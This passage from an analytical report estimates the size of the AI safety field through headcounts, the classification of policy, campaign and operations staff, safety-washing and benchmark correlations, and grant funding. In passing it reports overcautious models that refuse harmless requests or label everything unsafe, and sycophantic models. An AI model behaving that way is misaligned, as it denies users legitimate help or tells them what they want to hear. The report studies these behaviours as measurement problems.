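The 2025 headcount includes some ethics work because it lists whole organizations. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre and 15 each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study the social effects of AI. The Leverhulme researcher who thought perhaps a quarter of the center's work fitted was referring to AI:FAR and another group that tests AI systems and advises on policy. The researcher expected something similar at the Ada Lovelace Institute. If a quarter is right for all three, their 55 FTEs fall to about 14, and the headcount falls from 1,109 to 1,068.

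That quarter refers to the governance of transformative AI, so it fits a narrow definition. A broad definition could keep most of the 55. The table shows how much ethics and responsible-AI work adds to each count when the three institutes are left out and when they are included in full.

| Count | Without ethics or responsible AI | With it | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Roytburg and Miller, papers, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 6,442 | 124% |
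| Stanford HAI, papers, 2025 | 641 | 1,521 | 137% |
| 2025 headcount, FTEs | 1,054 | 1,109 | 5% |

Counting the mixed papers in the first row as safety papers would reduce the increase to 85%. The headcount barely changes because its author looked for organizations that work on AGI safety and included only a few that mainly study ethics. The academic who criticized its coverage pointed out that it omits university responsible-AI initiatives, such as one at Carnegie Mellon, which might belong under some definitions. A headcount based on a broad definition would require searching for such groups from the start.

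## Policy, advocacy, field-building and operations staff

Estimators disagree about whether to count people at safety organizations who never write a paper, such as a lobbyist, someone who runs a summer fellowship, or an accountant. Who gets counted depends partly on whether the estimate covers "researchers", "safety staff" or "people employed by safety organizations". An interpretability researcher at a safety nonprofit belongs to all three groups, while the nonprofit's accountant clearly belongs only to the last. A professor who works on alignment at an ordinary university belongs to the first two.

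Estimates often switch between counting different groups of people. A 2022 headcount, by the same author as the 2025 one, set out to count AI safety researchers but used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety. Some of its figures came from web pages that list an organization's researchers, and others from LinkedIn data on all of an organization's employees. It estimated about 400 FTEs, 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The past estimates it listed for comparison included counts of people working to reduce existential risk, researchers working full time on technical problems, and members of the effective altruism movement who worked on AI safety.

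### What the non-technical list contains

By 2025 the non-technical total had risen from about 100 to 489. The table groups the 45 organizations by the list's own categories.

| Category in the list | Organizations | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50), GovAI (40), AISI (25) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre (25), CSET (20) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | PauseAI (20), The Future Society (18) |
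| Forecasting, whistleblower support, watchdog | 3 | 26 | Epoch AI (20) |
| **Total** | **45** | **489** | |

These categories describe organizations, so they are a poor guide to what people do. "Governance" covers GovAI, an AI policy research institute, as well as the European Union's AI regulator and policy staff at OpenAI. "Research" includes 15 FTEs at Coefficient Giving, which mainly makes grants. Nobody appears under operations, although organizations of this size must have some operations staff.

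The list also seems to have become more inclusive since 2022, when commenters pressed the author to count only researchers who focused on safety. One thought that about 55 non-technical researchers was more accurate than the 93 then listed. The author removed two organizations that had no full-time researchers, moved a third to the technical list and lowered four other entries. Together, those seven entries and CSET, which stayed at 10, fell from 65 FTEs to 25. Additions elsewhere, including 5 for Coefficient Giving and 10 for people at unlisted organizations, helped keep the rounded total at 100.

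The entry for the Leverhulme Centre fell from 10 to 4 in that revision but is 25 in the 2025 list. A researcher there thinks only about a quarter of its work fits the category, so most of the apparent growth probably comes from counting more of the center's staff. Counting more staff in this way cannot explain the whole increase in the field's total from 2022 to 2025, because the 2025 list still has 325 FTEs without the advocacy groups and the European, British and American government bodies, more than three times the 2022 total.

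### Policy researchers

Policy researchers study questions such as which models a law should cover and how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development. The case for counting them is that a technical safeguard does little good if companies have no reason to use it. Many also share the aim of technical safety researchers and would probably work on something else if they weren't worried about AI.

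The argument against counting these staff is that their work affects AI systems only through other people's decisions, which is also the reasoning behind ETO's rule. The rule still includes governance measures and user training that may affect how a system performs or what side effects it has. A paper on how to train doctors to overrule a faulty diagnostic system would probably count, while one on whether hospitals should be liable for the system's mistakes probably would not.

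ETO also excludes studies of AI safety research itself, such as surveys of researchers. The 2022 headcount includes them as non-technical safety research and lists itself as an example. Some of the forecasting and survey work at Epoch AI and AI Impacts could therefore count in the 2022 headcount but not in ETO's estimate.

A count of technical research capacity can reasonably leave out policy researchers, but an estimate of how many people are trying to prevent AI catastrophes should include them on a separate line. That line will be less certain than the technical one, because much of the academic literature on AI policy comes from social scientists and lawyers outside the listed organizations. According to the headcount, over 300 Google Scholar profiles had the tag "AI governance" in 2025, compared with 45 in 2022, but researchers choose these tags themselves.

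### Government regulators

The European AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks in the new rules. Officials who can demand access to a model and fine its developer should be counted, with good reason, because they have more direct influence over these risks than most researchers.

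But the office also enforces rules on labeling chatbots and deepfakes, and a rule that developers of general-purpose models must maintain a copyright policy. When the Commission announced the office's structure in 2024, it also planned divisions for research, international engagement and general AI strategy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The number of safety staff depends on which of these divisions the estimator includes.

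| Part of the AI Office | Staff in 2026 | Headcount if this replaces the 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unit that evaluates the most advanced models | 36 | 1,095 |
| That unit and the compliance unit | 71 | 1,130 |
| Whole office | more than 140 | about 1,200 |

The first figure comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and the second from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The third comes from a Commission reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported earlier in the year in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The same reply put the AI safety unit, probably the one in the first row, at more than 40 staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the whole office had more than 125 staff in 2025, so the 50 people in the headcount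 were at most two-fifths of the office.

New posts are easy to count twice. AP reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, while Politis reported about 40 additional positions in the two units during 2027. These may be mostly the same jobs, so adding both figures to the current staff could overstate the office's size by about 40.

A narrow count should include the AI Office unit that deals with advanced models and leave out the office's other staff unless someone knows how they divide their time. A broad count of all AI regulators is harder, because it would have to include staff at the national authorities in the member states, which will enforce much of the AI Act, as well as the whole AI Office.

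### Campaigners

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, has 20 FTEs on the list, and ControlAI has 10. People rarely take such jobs for commercial reasons, so campaigners do well on a purpose test and on the counterfactual test. But they produce no safety methods, and it is hard to tell whether a campaign has reduced any risk. An AI governance grantmaker argued in 2026 that even experienced advocates learn little about which of their actions helped, and often disagree strongly about it. As with evaluations, doubt about whether the work succeeds is a weak reason to exclude it from a count of effort.

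Volunteers are harder to count. Suppose a campaign has 20 full-time employees and 400 volunteers who each give two hours a week. The volunteers contribute 800 hours a week, which equals another 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 40 hours each. The campaign's size could then be reported as 20 staff, 40 FTEs or 420 people. An estimate that includes these volunteers should also include people who do unpaid technical research in the evenings.

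### Training programs and trainees

Field-building means bringing people into the field and helping them find work, for example by running fellowships or advising on careers. The 2025 headcount puts much of this work in its technical list, where it is easy to overlook. MATS, which pairs trainees with research mentors, has 20 FTEs on that list, and Constellation, a research center that also runs fellowships and an incubator for new organizations, has 18. Together they make up about 6% of the 620 active technical FTEs.

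MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded safety organizations. These are the program's own figures, and some participants would have entered the field anyway, but the figures are a reasonable argument for counting the staff who run the program. A count of research capacity should still exclude them, because their contribution will show up in it once their trainees have jobs.

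The trainees outnumber the staff. A spring 2026 review of hiring in AI safety estimated that 2,000–2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships during the year, with a rough guess in the mid-hundreds for governance programs. If each technical fellow worked full time for three months, together they would contribute 500–625 FTEs, roughly as many as the whole technical list of 2025. The true contribution may be below 500, since some programs are shorter. Counting each fellow as a full-time researcher would instead add 2,000–2,500, about twice the headcount's total for the entire field.

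Fellows are also likely to appear on more than one list. A PhD student might spend three months of the year on a fellowship and nine in her university research group. The university lists her all year, and the fellowship lists her in its summer cohort. Adding the two lists counts her twice, although she contributes 0.25 FTE to the fellowship and 0.75 to the research group. If she did two fellowships and then joined a company in December, she could appear four times in an annual headcount.

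The 2022 headcount had a similar problem with its separate entry for people who wrote on the Alignment Forum. A commenter pointed out that four or five of the site's top authors already worked at listed organizations. The author then looked up everyone who had posted there in the previous six months and found about 80 who were not counted elsewhere, including academics, independent researchers and MATS trainees.

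Senior people hold two positions as well. According to Politis, the AI Office's chief scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission's work. Adding all 60 to the office's staff would probably double-count some people whom universities or institutes already list. Estimators can avoid this by matching names across lists and making sure that no one's shares add up to more than one. If only staff totals are available, they can at least leave out advisers, visiting fellows and mentors, who usually have a main job elsewhere.

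### Grantmakers and operations staff

Grantmakers decide which safety projects get money, so they need to understand the work well enough to judge it. The 2026 review cites an estimate that 30–60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. If all 15 FTEs at Coefficient Giving are grantmakers, counting the remaining grantmakers would add at most 45 people, or 4%, to the headcount. That is small enough that estimators need not spend long deciding whether to include them.

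Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment, offices and events. There are many more of them, and whether to count them is harder to settle. One reason to count them is that researchers would otherwise have to do these tasks themselves. The 2026 review describes senior operations jobs as among the hardest to fill and argues that one good head of operations can allow an organization to hire several more researchers. One reason not to count them is that much of their work is not specific to AI safety. An accountant, for example, does much the same work at a safety laboratory as at a furniture company.

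One possible compromise is to count only operations jobs that require knowledge of AI safety. Organizations often hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, while program managers usually need to know it already. But nearly every operations job at a small organization requires some familiarity with the field, because each person does several kinds of work. The rule would therefore count someone who does the accounts at a five-person nonprofit but exclude someone who does them at a 100-person one.

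Counting operations staff also makes independent organizations look larger relative to company teams. A nonprofit with 30 researchers might have 10 operations staff and count as 40 people. A team of 30 researchers at Google DeepMind counts as 30, because it relies on the company's own lawyers and recruiters, whom an estimator would not include. A fair comparison has to leave out the nonprofit's operations staff or add a share of the company's. However, all staff should count when the field is compared with figures from other fields that include everyone, such as the Nature Conservancy's total.

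### Compliance staff at ordinary companies

A broader definition of AI governance also includes people who make sure that a bank or a phone company uses AI lawfully. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) trains and certifies them. Its announcement of an AI governance certificate, reproduced in Jacob (2024), *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification*, presents the certificate as proof that someone can ensure safety and trust in AI.

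Some of their work resembles safety work. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by IAPP and the software company Credo AI, the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS describes a team, open to any employee, that attacks its AI tools to find weaknesses before release. Mastercard's governance staff screen AI projects across the company and focus on those that use personal data or could harm people, society or Mastercard's reputation. They bring in a lawyer if a project might infringe someone's intellectual property.

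The report's foreword presents AI governance largely as a way to give businesses the certainty they need to adopt AI. That purpose is very different from preventing catastrophes, so few AI governance staff would belong in a narrow count. The work is also common. IAPP surveyed about 670 people in spring 2024, and 77% said their organizations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those whose organizations did not yet use AI.

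Respondents expected their organizations to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year. Across the survey's 671 organizations alone, that comes to almost 6,600 people, about six times the 2025 headcount. The calculation is rough, because two respondents may have described the same company and the figure is a forecast of need, not a count of existing staff. It also doesn't account for hours. If each person spent a tenth of the week on AI governance, the total would be 660 FTEs.

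Many people doing AI governance would be part-time, since organizations often give the task to people who already have another job. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80% of respondents had taken on duties beyond privacy, and 68% of those had taken on AI governance, or 54% of all respondents. IAPP has more than 80,000 members, according to *J. Trevor Hughes, CIPP*, its profile of its chief executive. If the same proportion of members had such duties, about 43,500 people would be doing some AI governance. At only 5% of their time, they would contribute nearly 2,200 FTEs, twice as many as the specialist field. Members may differ from respondents, but the group would still be large after any plausible correction.

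An estimate that includes compliance staff mostly measures how many companies use AI and have to follow rules about it. A broad count should list these staff separately, in full-time equivalents, and leave out committee members who only attend a monthly meeting.

### One organization with 40 employees

Suppose a nonprofit employs 40 people full time. Twelve do technical research and six do policy research. Seven run a fellowship, five campaign for new laws, two make small grants and eight work in operations. The fellowship also takes 24 trainees, who each work full time for three months.

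| Who counts | People | FTEs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical researchers | 12 | 12 |
| All researchers | 18 | 18 |
| Program staff, meaning everyone except operations | 32 | 32 |
| All employees | 40 | 40 |
| All employees and trainees | 64 | 46 |

An estimator who wants to know how much research the nonprofit can do should use 18, and add the trainees' 6 FTEs if they do their own research. A career adviser might prefer 40, because operations jobs are open to people who want to help but do not do research. The figure of 64 is suitable only for showing how many people passed through during the year.

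The choice also affects measured growth. If the nonprofit outsources the work of its eight operations staff, its total falls from 40 to 32, although the same work continues. If it then hires eight more campaigners, the total returns to 40, although it has had 18 researchers throughout.

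## Relabeling and safety-washing

Estimators often find safety work by its name, so a count can rise or fall even when nobody is hired or changes jobs. If a company starts calling its content-filter team "AI safety", a search of job titles will show more safety staff. This is relabeling, or renaming existing work without changing it. Safety-washing is presenting work, knowingly or not, as safety progress when it does little or nothing specific for safety.

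Labels can make a count too high when companies present capability gains as safety progress, managers rename existing teams, or researchers reframe papers to suit funders or reviewers. They can also make it too low when people who do safety work start calling it something else.

### Where the term came from

The term "safety-washing" spread among people worried about advanced AI after *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) compared the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to misrepresent their projects. His example was a new company that wanted to train AI models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project did more harm than good, but said he knew the company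 only from its website. A commenter who had worked in AI ethics remembered hearing "safety-washing" often in 2018.

Scholl suspected that some greenwashing, such as hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, does a little good, and that some of the people who put up the signs really care. One commenter described a sincere case of the same problem in AI. He had left a well-paid job for a traineeship in AI policy at the European Parliament because it looked like contributing to safety, though he had only a strained explanation of how it would help.

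A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show objectively that a company has got it wrong. One response is to measure whether work improves safety more than it improves everything else.

### Testing whether safety scores follow capability

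Ren, Basart and colleagues made the best-known attempt to do this in *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper with the same title as Scholl's post. They define safety-washing as work that people mistake for safety research although it improves safety no more than it improves other properties. They asked which safety benchmarks a developer could do better on just by building a more capable model.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most:

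capabilities score = sum over benchmarks of (weight × rescaled score)

Among the 26 chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. The scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. With no ties, the formula for this rank correlation is:

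rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. If four models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

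| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −31.4% |
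| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biological weapons knowledge | Lacking it | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. By that standard, QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers have used to study scalable oversight, measure much the same thing as ordinary capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

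A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to its correlation. Robustness to older text attacks correlated at up to 81.5%, while resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively. Results could also differ widely between two measures of the same property. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 20.1%.

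The Brier score behaves this way because it also depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score adds a term equal to accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Since lower scores are better, a company could report better "calibration" after making its model more accurate but no better calibrated.

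### Why a high correlation does not make work useless

A rank correlation compares models with each other, so it can miss an improvement that they all share. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on a safety benchmark, with the more capable models scoring higher. A new kind of safety training then adds 15 points to each score. The rank correlation between capability and safety score is 100% before and after, although the safety training produced the whole gain.

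Safety work may also have caused some of the correlation. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the paper, noted that more capable models tend to be newer, so developers may have used more safety research in training them. The author adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and did not claim that they would persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. The post gives TruthfulQA as an example of a correlation that changed, since scores seemed to follow capability less closely among weaker models.

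Another commenter asked about the size of the gains. A benchmark can correlate almost perfectly with capability and still be no use for advertising a new model if every model scores between 50% and 52%. adamk accepted that the spread of scores matters as well as the correlation.

Ren and colleagues conclude that if more capable models will have a safety property anyway, researchers should work on something else. This is close to a counterfactual test and gives donors a reason to be cautious, but it is a weak reason to remove papers from a count. Alignment training and scalable oversight are two areas whose benchmarks did badly in the study, and removing the conference tracker's papers on them would cut its total by 27%, from 2,328 to 1,707. That cut would be made without checking whether those papers use the benchmarks. The study also left out areas with no established benchmarks, including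 transparency, so it offers little guidance on interpretability papers.

### Results from newer models

Later studies support the general warning but not a fixed list of good and bad benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to their rankings on capability tests than to each other. The patterns were similar in models released before and after October 2024.

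One example is the accuracy score on BBQ, a bias test. A typical question says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may miss it because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on this score matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A higher score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

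Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to agree, sometimes more than benchmarks on the same subject. A shared format could explain part of the contrast between TruthfulQA, which was multiple-choice in the 2024 study, and the jailbreak tests, which are not. It cannot explain the high correlation for MT-Bench, where a language model grades free-form answers.

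*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) studied AI agent safety by testing up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behavior in records of agents at work, scores had a correlation with general knowledge of 0.71 under one scoring method and 0.16 under another. The second correlation had been 0.85 when only nine models had been tested. Correlations from a handful of models therefore deserve little trust, and even the 26 chat models of 2024 are a small sample.

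Larger models may already have gone from more sycophantic to less sycophantic than smaller ones in at least one model family. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models, on a scale where higher means more sycophantic. In the Gemini 2.5 generation, Pro scored worse than Flash, at 1.94 against 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, Pro scored slightly better, at 1.46 against 1.53. This fits a 2024 prediction by adamk and colleagues that more capable models would come to be less sycophantic, though two generations from one company are weak evidence.

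The clearest recent case of capability passing for safety comes from plans that language models write for robots. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) breaks the share of safe plans roughly into two parts:

safe plans = plans the robot can carry out × share of safe intentions

If safe intentions stay at 50% but a larger model raises the share of workable plans from 40% to 90%, the share of safe plans rises from 20% to 45%. Across 18 open models, safe intentions improved with size at about a sixth of the rate of workable plans, so the larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

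*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind and reports that some safety properties improve with model size, some get worse, and many are flat or mixed. An estimator using such results should look for a recent test of the particular benchmark and kind of model.

### Renamed teams and institutes

A count of safety staff can depend heavily on job titles. Mint reported a count of 373 by Glass.ai, which Olson (2026) had asked to investigate for the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Glass.ai looked for people whose work involved aligning AI with human values, keeping it secure or protecting users' mental health. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", so a company could not have raised the figure much just by changing titles.

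Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 headcount found 40. Putting both figures in one series would suggest that Anthropic's safety staff tripled in about six months, but Glass.ai used a more generous rule for who counts. Anthropic replied that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, which amounts to counting staff by the purpose of their work.

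Safety teams and institutes also close or change their names. OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in 2023, promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, and dissolved it within a year. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An estimator who searched for organizations with "safety" in their names would now miss both institutes. The British one accounts for 75 FTEs in the 2025 headcount, or about 7% of the total. A new name can also come with new priorities, so the estimator should check what the staff do before reusing the old figure.

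Gains and losses of this kind can offset each other in the total. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff. It renames a 40-person content-filter team "safety" and moves 30 safety researchers into a product group without changing their work. A count by team name gives 110, which is only 10 too high, but it wrongly includes the 40 content-filter staff and omits the 30 researchers.

People who actually change jobs are harder to classify. Suppose an AI company moves 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, 50 to each. Their work is new, so this isn't relabeling, but how many of them count depends on the definition. A definition that includes work on any harm from AI would add all 150. A definition like ETO's, which leaves out most privacy work, might add about 100. The Future of Life Institute's definition covers protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks, so an estimator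 who extended it from research to engineering might add only the 50 in security. If the engineers return to products after six months, each figure falls by half in full-time equivalents for the year.

Such a transfer would more than double the 119 people that Glass.ai found at Anthropic. An estimate should list it separately, with the date of the move and the engineers' new tasks, until there is evidence that they have stayed.

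### New authors or new labels?

The conference tracker also records which safety papers had a connection to a known safety organization, training program or funder. It counts a connection when the authors' affiliations or the acknowledgments include a name from a list and a language model verifies the match. Such connections appeared in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved.

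Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, since one paper more or less moves the share by 11 percentage points. Comparing 2026 with all the earlier years is more reliable. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers have a connection, so around 450 of the 1,350 from 2019 to 2025 must have one, or a third. The share still halved in 2026. The compilers think they missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

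Most of the growth therefore comes from papers with no known link to the specialist field, which rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026. The compilers conclude that outside researchers are driving the growth. Those researchers may have taken up new problems, or they may be doing much the same work as before and describing it in terms that are now popular. The list of organizations may also be missing new ones.

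Relabeling alone could account for some of the growth, because the tracker relies on titles and abstracts, where authors put the terms they want readers to notice.

Relabeling is a more plausible explanation for topics that already had large literatures. Two of these, interpretability and adversarial robustness, together make up 955 papers, or 41% of the total. Tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring were almost absent from the conferences in the early years, so the 142 papers on them are probably new work.

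An estimator could check roughly how many of the 804 papers are relabeled by drawing 100 at random and comparing each with what its senior author published three years before. If the methods, data and kind of failure studied are the same and only the introduction has changed, the paper is probably relabeled. If the author has moved to a different problem or has only just started publishing, the paper is probably new work. If 30 of the 100 turned out to be relabeled, the estimate for all 804 would be about 240, give or take 70.

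A relabeled paper can still belong in the count. Under a broad definition, someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 may already have been doing safety work. In that case, the estimator should add that person's earlier papers to the counts for the years they appeared, which lowers the growth rate without changing the latest total.

### How much of this is deliberate

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safety-washing happens. People treat work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. To look responsible, companies report safety scores that rise with capability. Researchers emphasize safety in grant applications although their work mostly advances capabilities. All three are plausible, but Ren and colleagues do not measure how common any of them is.

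Their most specific complaint is that Google DeepMind and other developers used a version of BBQ with clear answers to measure safety, although its creators had included it only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. They call this a mistake and do not accuse anyone of deception. Scholl's example is based on a website and a guess. The companies Olson approached gave her no staff figures, so there was no published total they could have inflated. They may have been reluctant to claim staff for a vague category, or to be held to a number.

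Deliberate inflation surely happens sometimes, since money and reputation depend on the safety label, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much. An estimator who cut every company's figure by a fifth to allow for dishonesty would be adding an error of unknown size. Counting does not require judging motives, though, because a paper that does nothing for safety should be excluded whatever the reason for its label.

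### Checks that an estimator can run

An estimator can remove "safety", "alignment" and similar words from a sample of abstracts, along with author names and employers, and have two people classify the work from what remains. Suppose a search finds 200 papers labeled as safety. If both readers accept 140, both reject 30, and they disagree about the other 30, the estimator can report a range of 140 to 170 safety papers.

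The same readers should also check papers without the label. If they find 2 safety papers in a random sample of 200, and there are 5,000 unlabeled papers, the best estimate is 50 missing papers. But the sample is small, so the true number could easily be anywhere from about 6 to 180. People who estimate the field's size usually check only for labeled papers that don't belong, which biases their corrected counts downward.

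When a company reorganizes, an estimator can tell a renamed team from a new one by taking a list of names from one year and checking what those people work on the next. The same check also finds safety researchers who have moved to a product group. Without names, the estimator can at least mark the years in which the company reorganized and avoid calculating growth across them.

A claim that a method makes AI safer can be checked by comparing the same model's safety and capability scores with and without the method. A method that raises resistance to jailbreaks from 60% to 80% and leaves general knowledge unchanged has a specific effect on safety. Evidence that a larger model scores better on both does not, on its own, show such an effect.

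A model can get a good safety score by being too cautious to be useful. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" gets 0.690 on the main measure, more than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. Desai and colleagues found that models that are good at refusing harmful requests tend to be bad at accepting harmless ones, so the estimator should check both.

One option is to ask researchers to explain in writing how their paper connects to safety. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2024 study, had earlier introduced a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk. In the comments on Scholl's post, one critic compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students rush through before a deadline, and worried that it would encourage people with nothing to say about safety to say something anyway. One of Hendrycks's colleagues replied that others can at least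 challenge a specific written claim, and suggested requiring it only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding. An estimator can use the answers to find the claimed connection quickly, but still has to judge whether it holds.

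## Deciding which money counts as safety spending

Money is harder to classify than people. A researcher can usually say how she divides her week, but an AI company buys chips for all its teams, and the same chips may train a new model one day and test its safeguards the next. Companies rarely publish a separate safety budget, so outsiders mostly see the grants that donors announce and a few round numbers that companies release.

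### Philanthropic grants

Grants are the easiest money to find. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gets its higher 2025 figure, $409 million, by adding up the public grant lists of two funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). This total and Coefficient Giving's $351 million cover different things, since Coefficient Giving's description of its figure does not mention policy work. The public lists also keep changing. The 2025 figure for the global catastrophic risks fund fell by $12 million within two weeks in autumn 2026.

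The bulletin's 2025 figures for all funders add up to about $566 million, before allowing for overlaps. Replacing the bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving with Coefficient Giving's own would lower the total to $508 million.

Investments are harder to classify than grants. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, but it also intends to advance AI capabilities. Counting the $8 billion as safety spending would add 14 times the total of all 2025 grants. It is better to leave the money out until the company shows how it divides its spending between safety and capabilities, because investors expect a return and the company's name is weak evidence of what its staff do.

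### Committed money and money counted twice

Many grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Together these commitments total at least $138 million, but only about $58 million a year if both organizations spend the money evenly. While funding is growing fast, new commitments each year are well above what organizations spend on work that year. If donors cut back, spending would exceed new commitments while organizations used up old grants.

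The gap between money committed and money paid out can be large even within a single year. The bulletin cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million. The bulletin estimates the Foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 at $250 million, but this is partly a guess because the Foundation has not published a list of those grants.

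Double counting happens when an estimate adds a funder's grant to the grantee's own report of the same money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. Coefficient Giving was among the supporters, and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the grant record, lists its grant as $28,675,000 over three years. Adding the two figures gives almost $59 million, but FAR.AI may have received little more than half of that. Spread evenly, the recorded grant comes to about $9.6 million a year.

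Money that passes through a fund can be counted more times than money given directly. The AI Safety Fund received money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Schmidt Sciences, the investor Jaan Tallinn and other philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A company's contribution could therefore appear in its own safety spending, in the fund's grants and in the income of the laboratory that receives the grant.

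The simplest way to avoid counting the same money twice is to count it only once, either when it leaves the original donor or when the last recipient spends it. Counting at the donor's end is easier because there are fewer donors than grantees, but counting at the recipient's end gives a better picture of the work under way.

By default, Coefficient Giving and its main funding partner donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. The same investment could therefore be counted as AI spending in one list and as a malaria grant in another. The bulletin reports that these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

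### Government institutes

A government institute's budget may pay for staff, computing, tests of new models and grants to outside researchers. It can also include private money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, and the bulletin lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among its backers. The public figures don't show how much each backer gave, so an estimator who has already counted the backers' own spending can't subtract their shares and should list the whole fund separately.

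Totals should list donated computing separately from cash because its stated value may be higher than its cost to the donor. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If that value reflects what customers would pay, the gift may cost NVIDIA much less.

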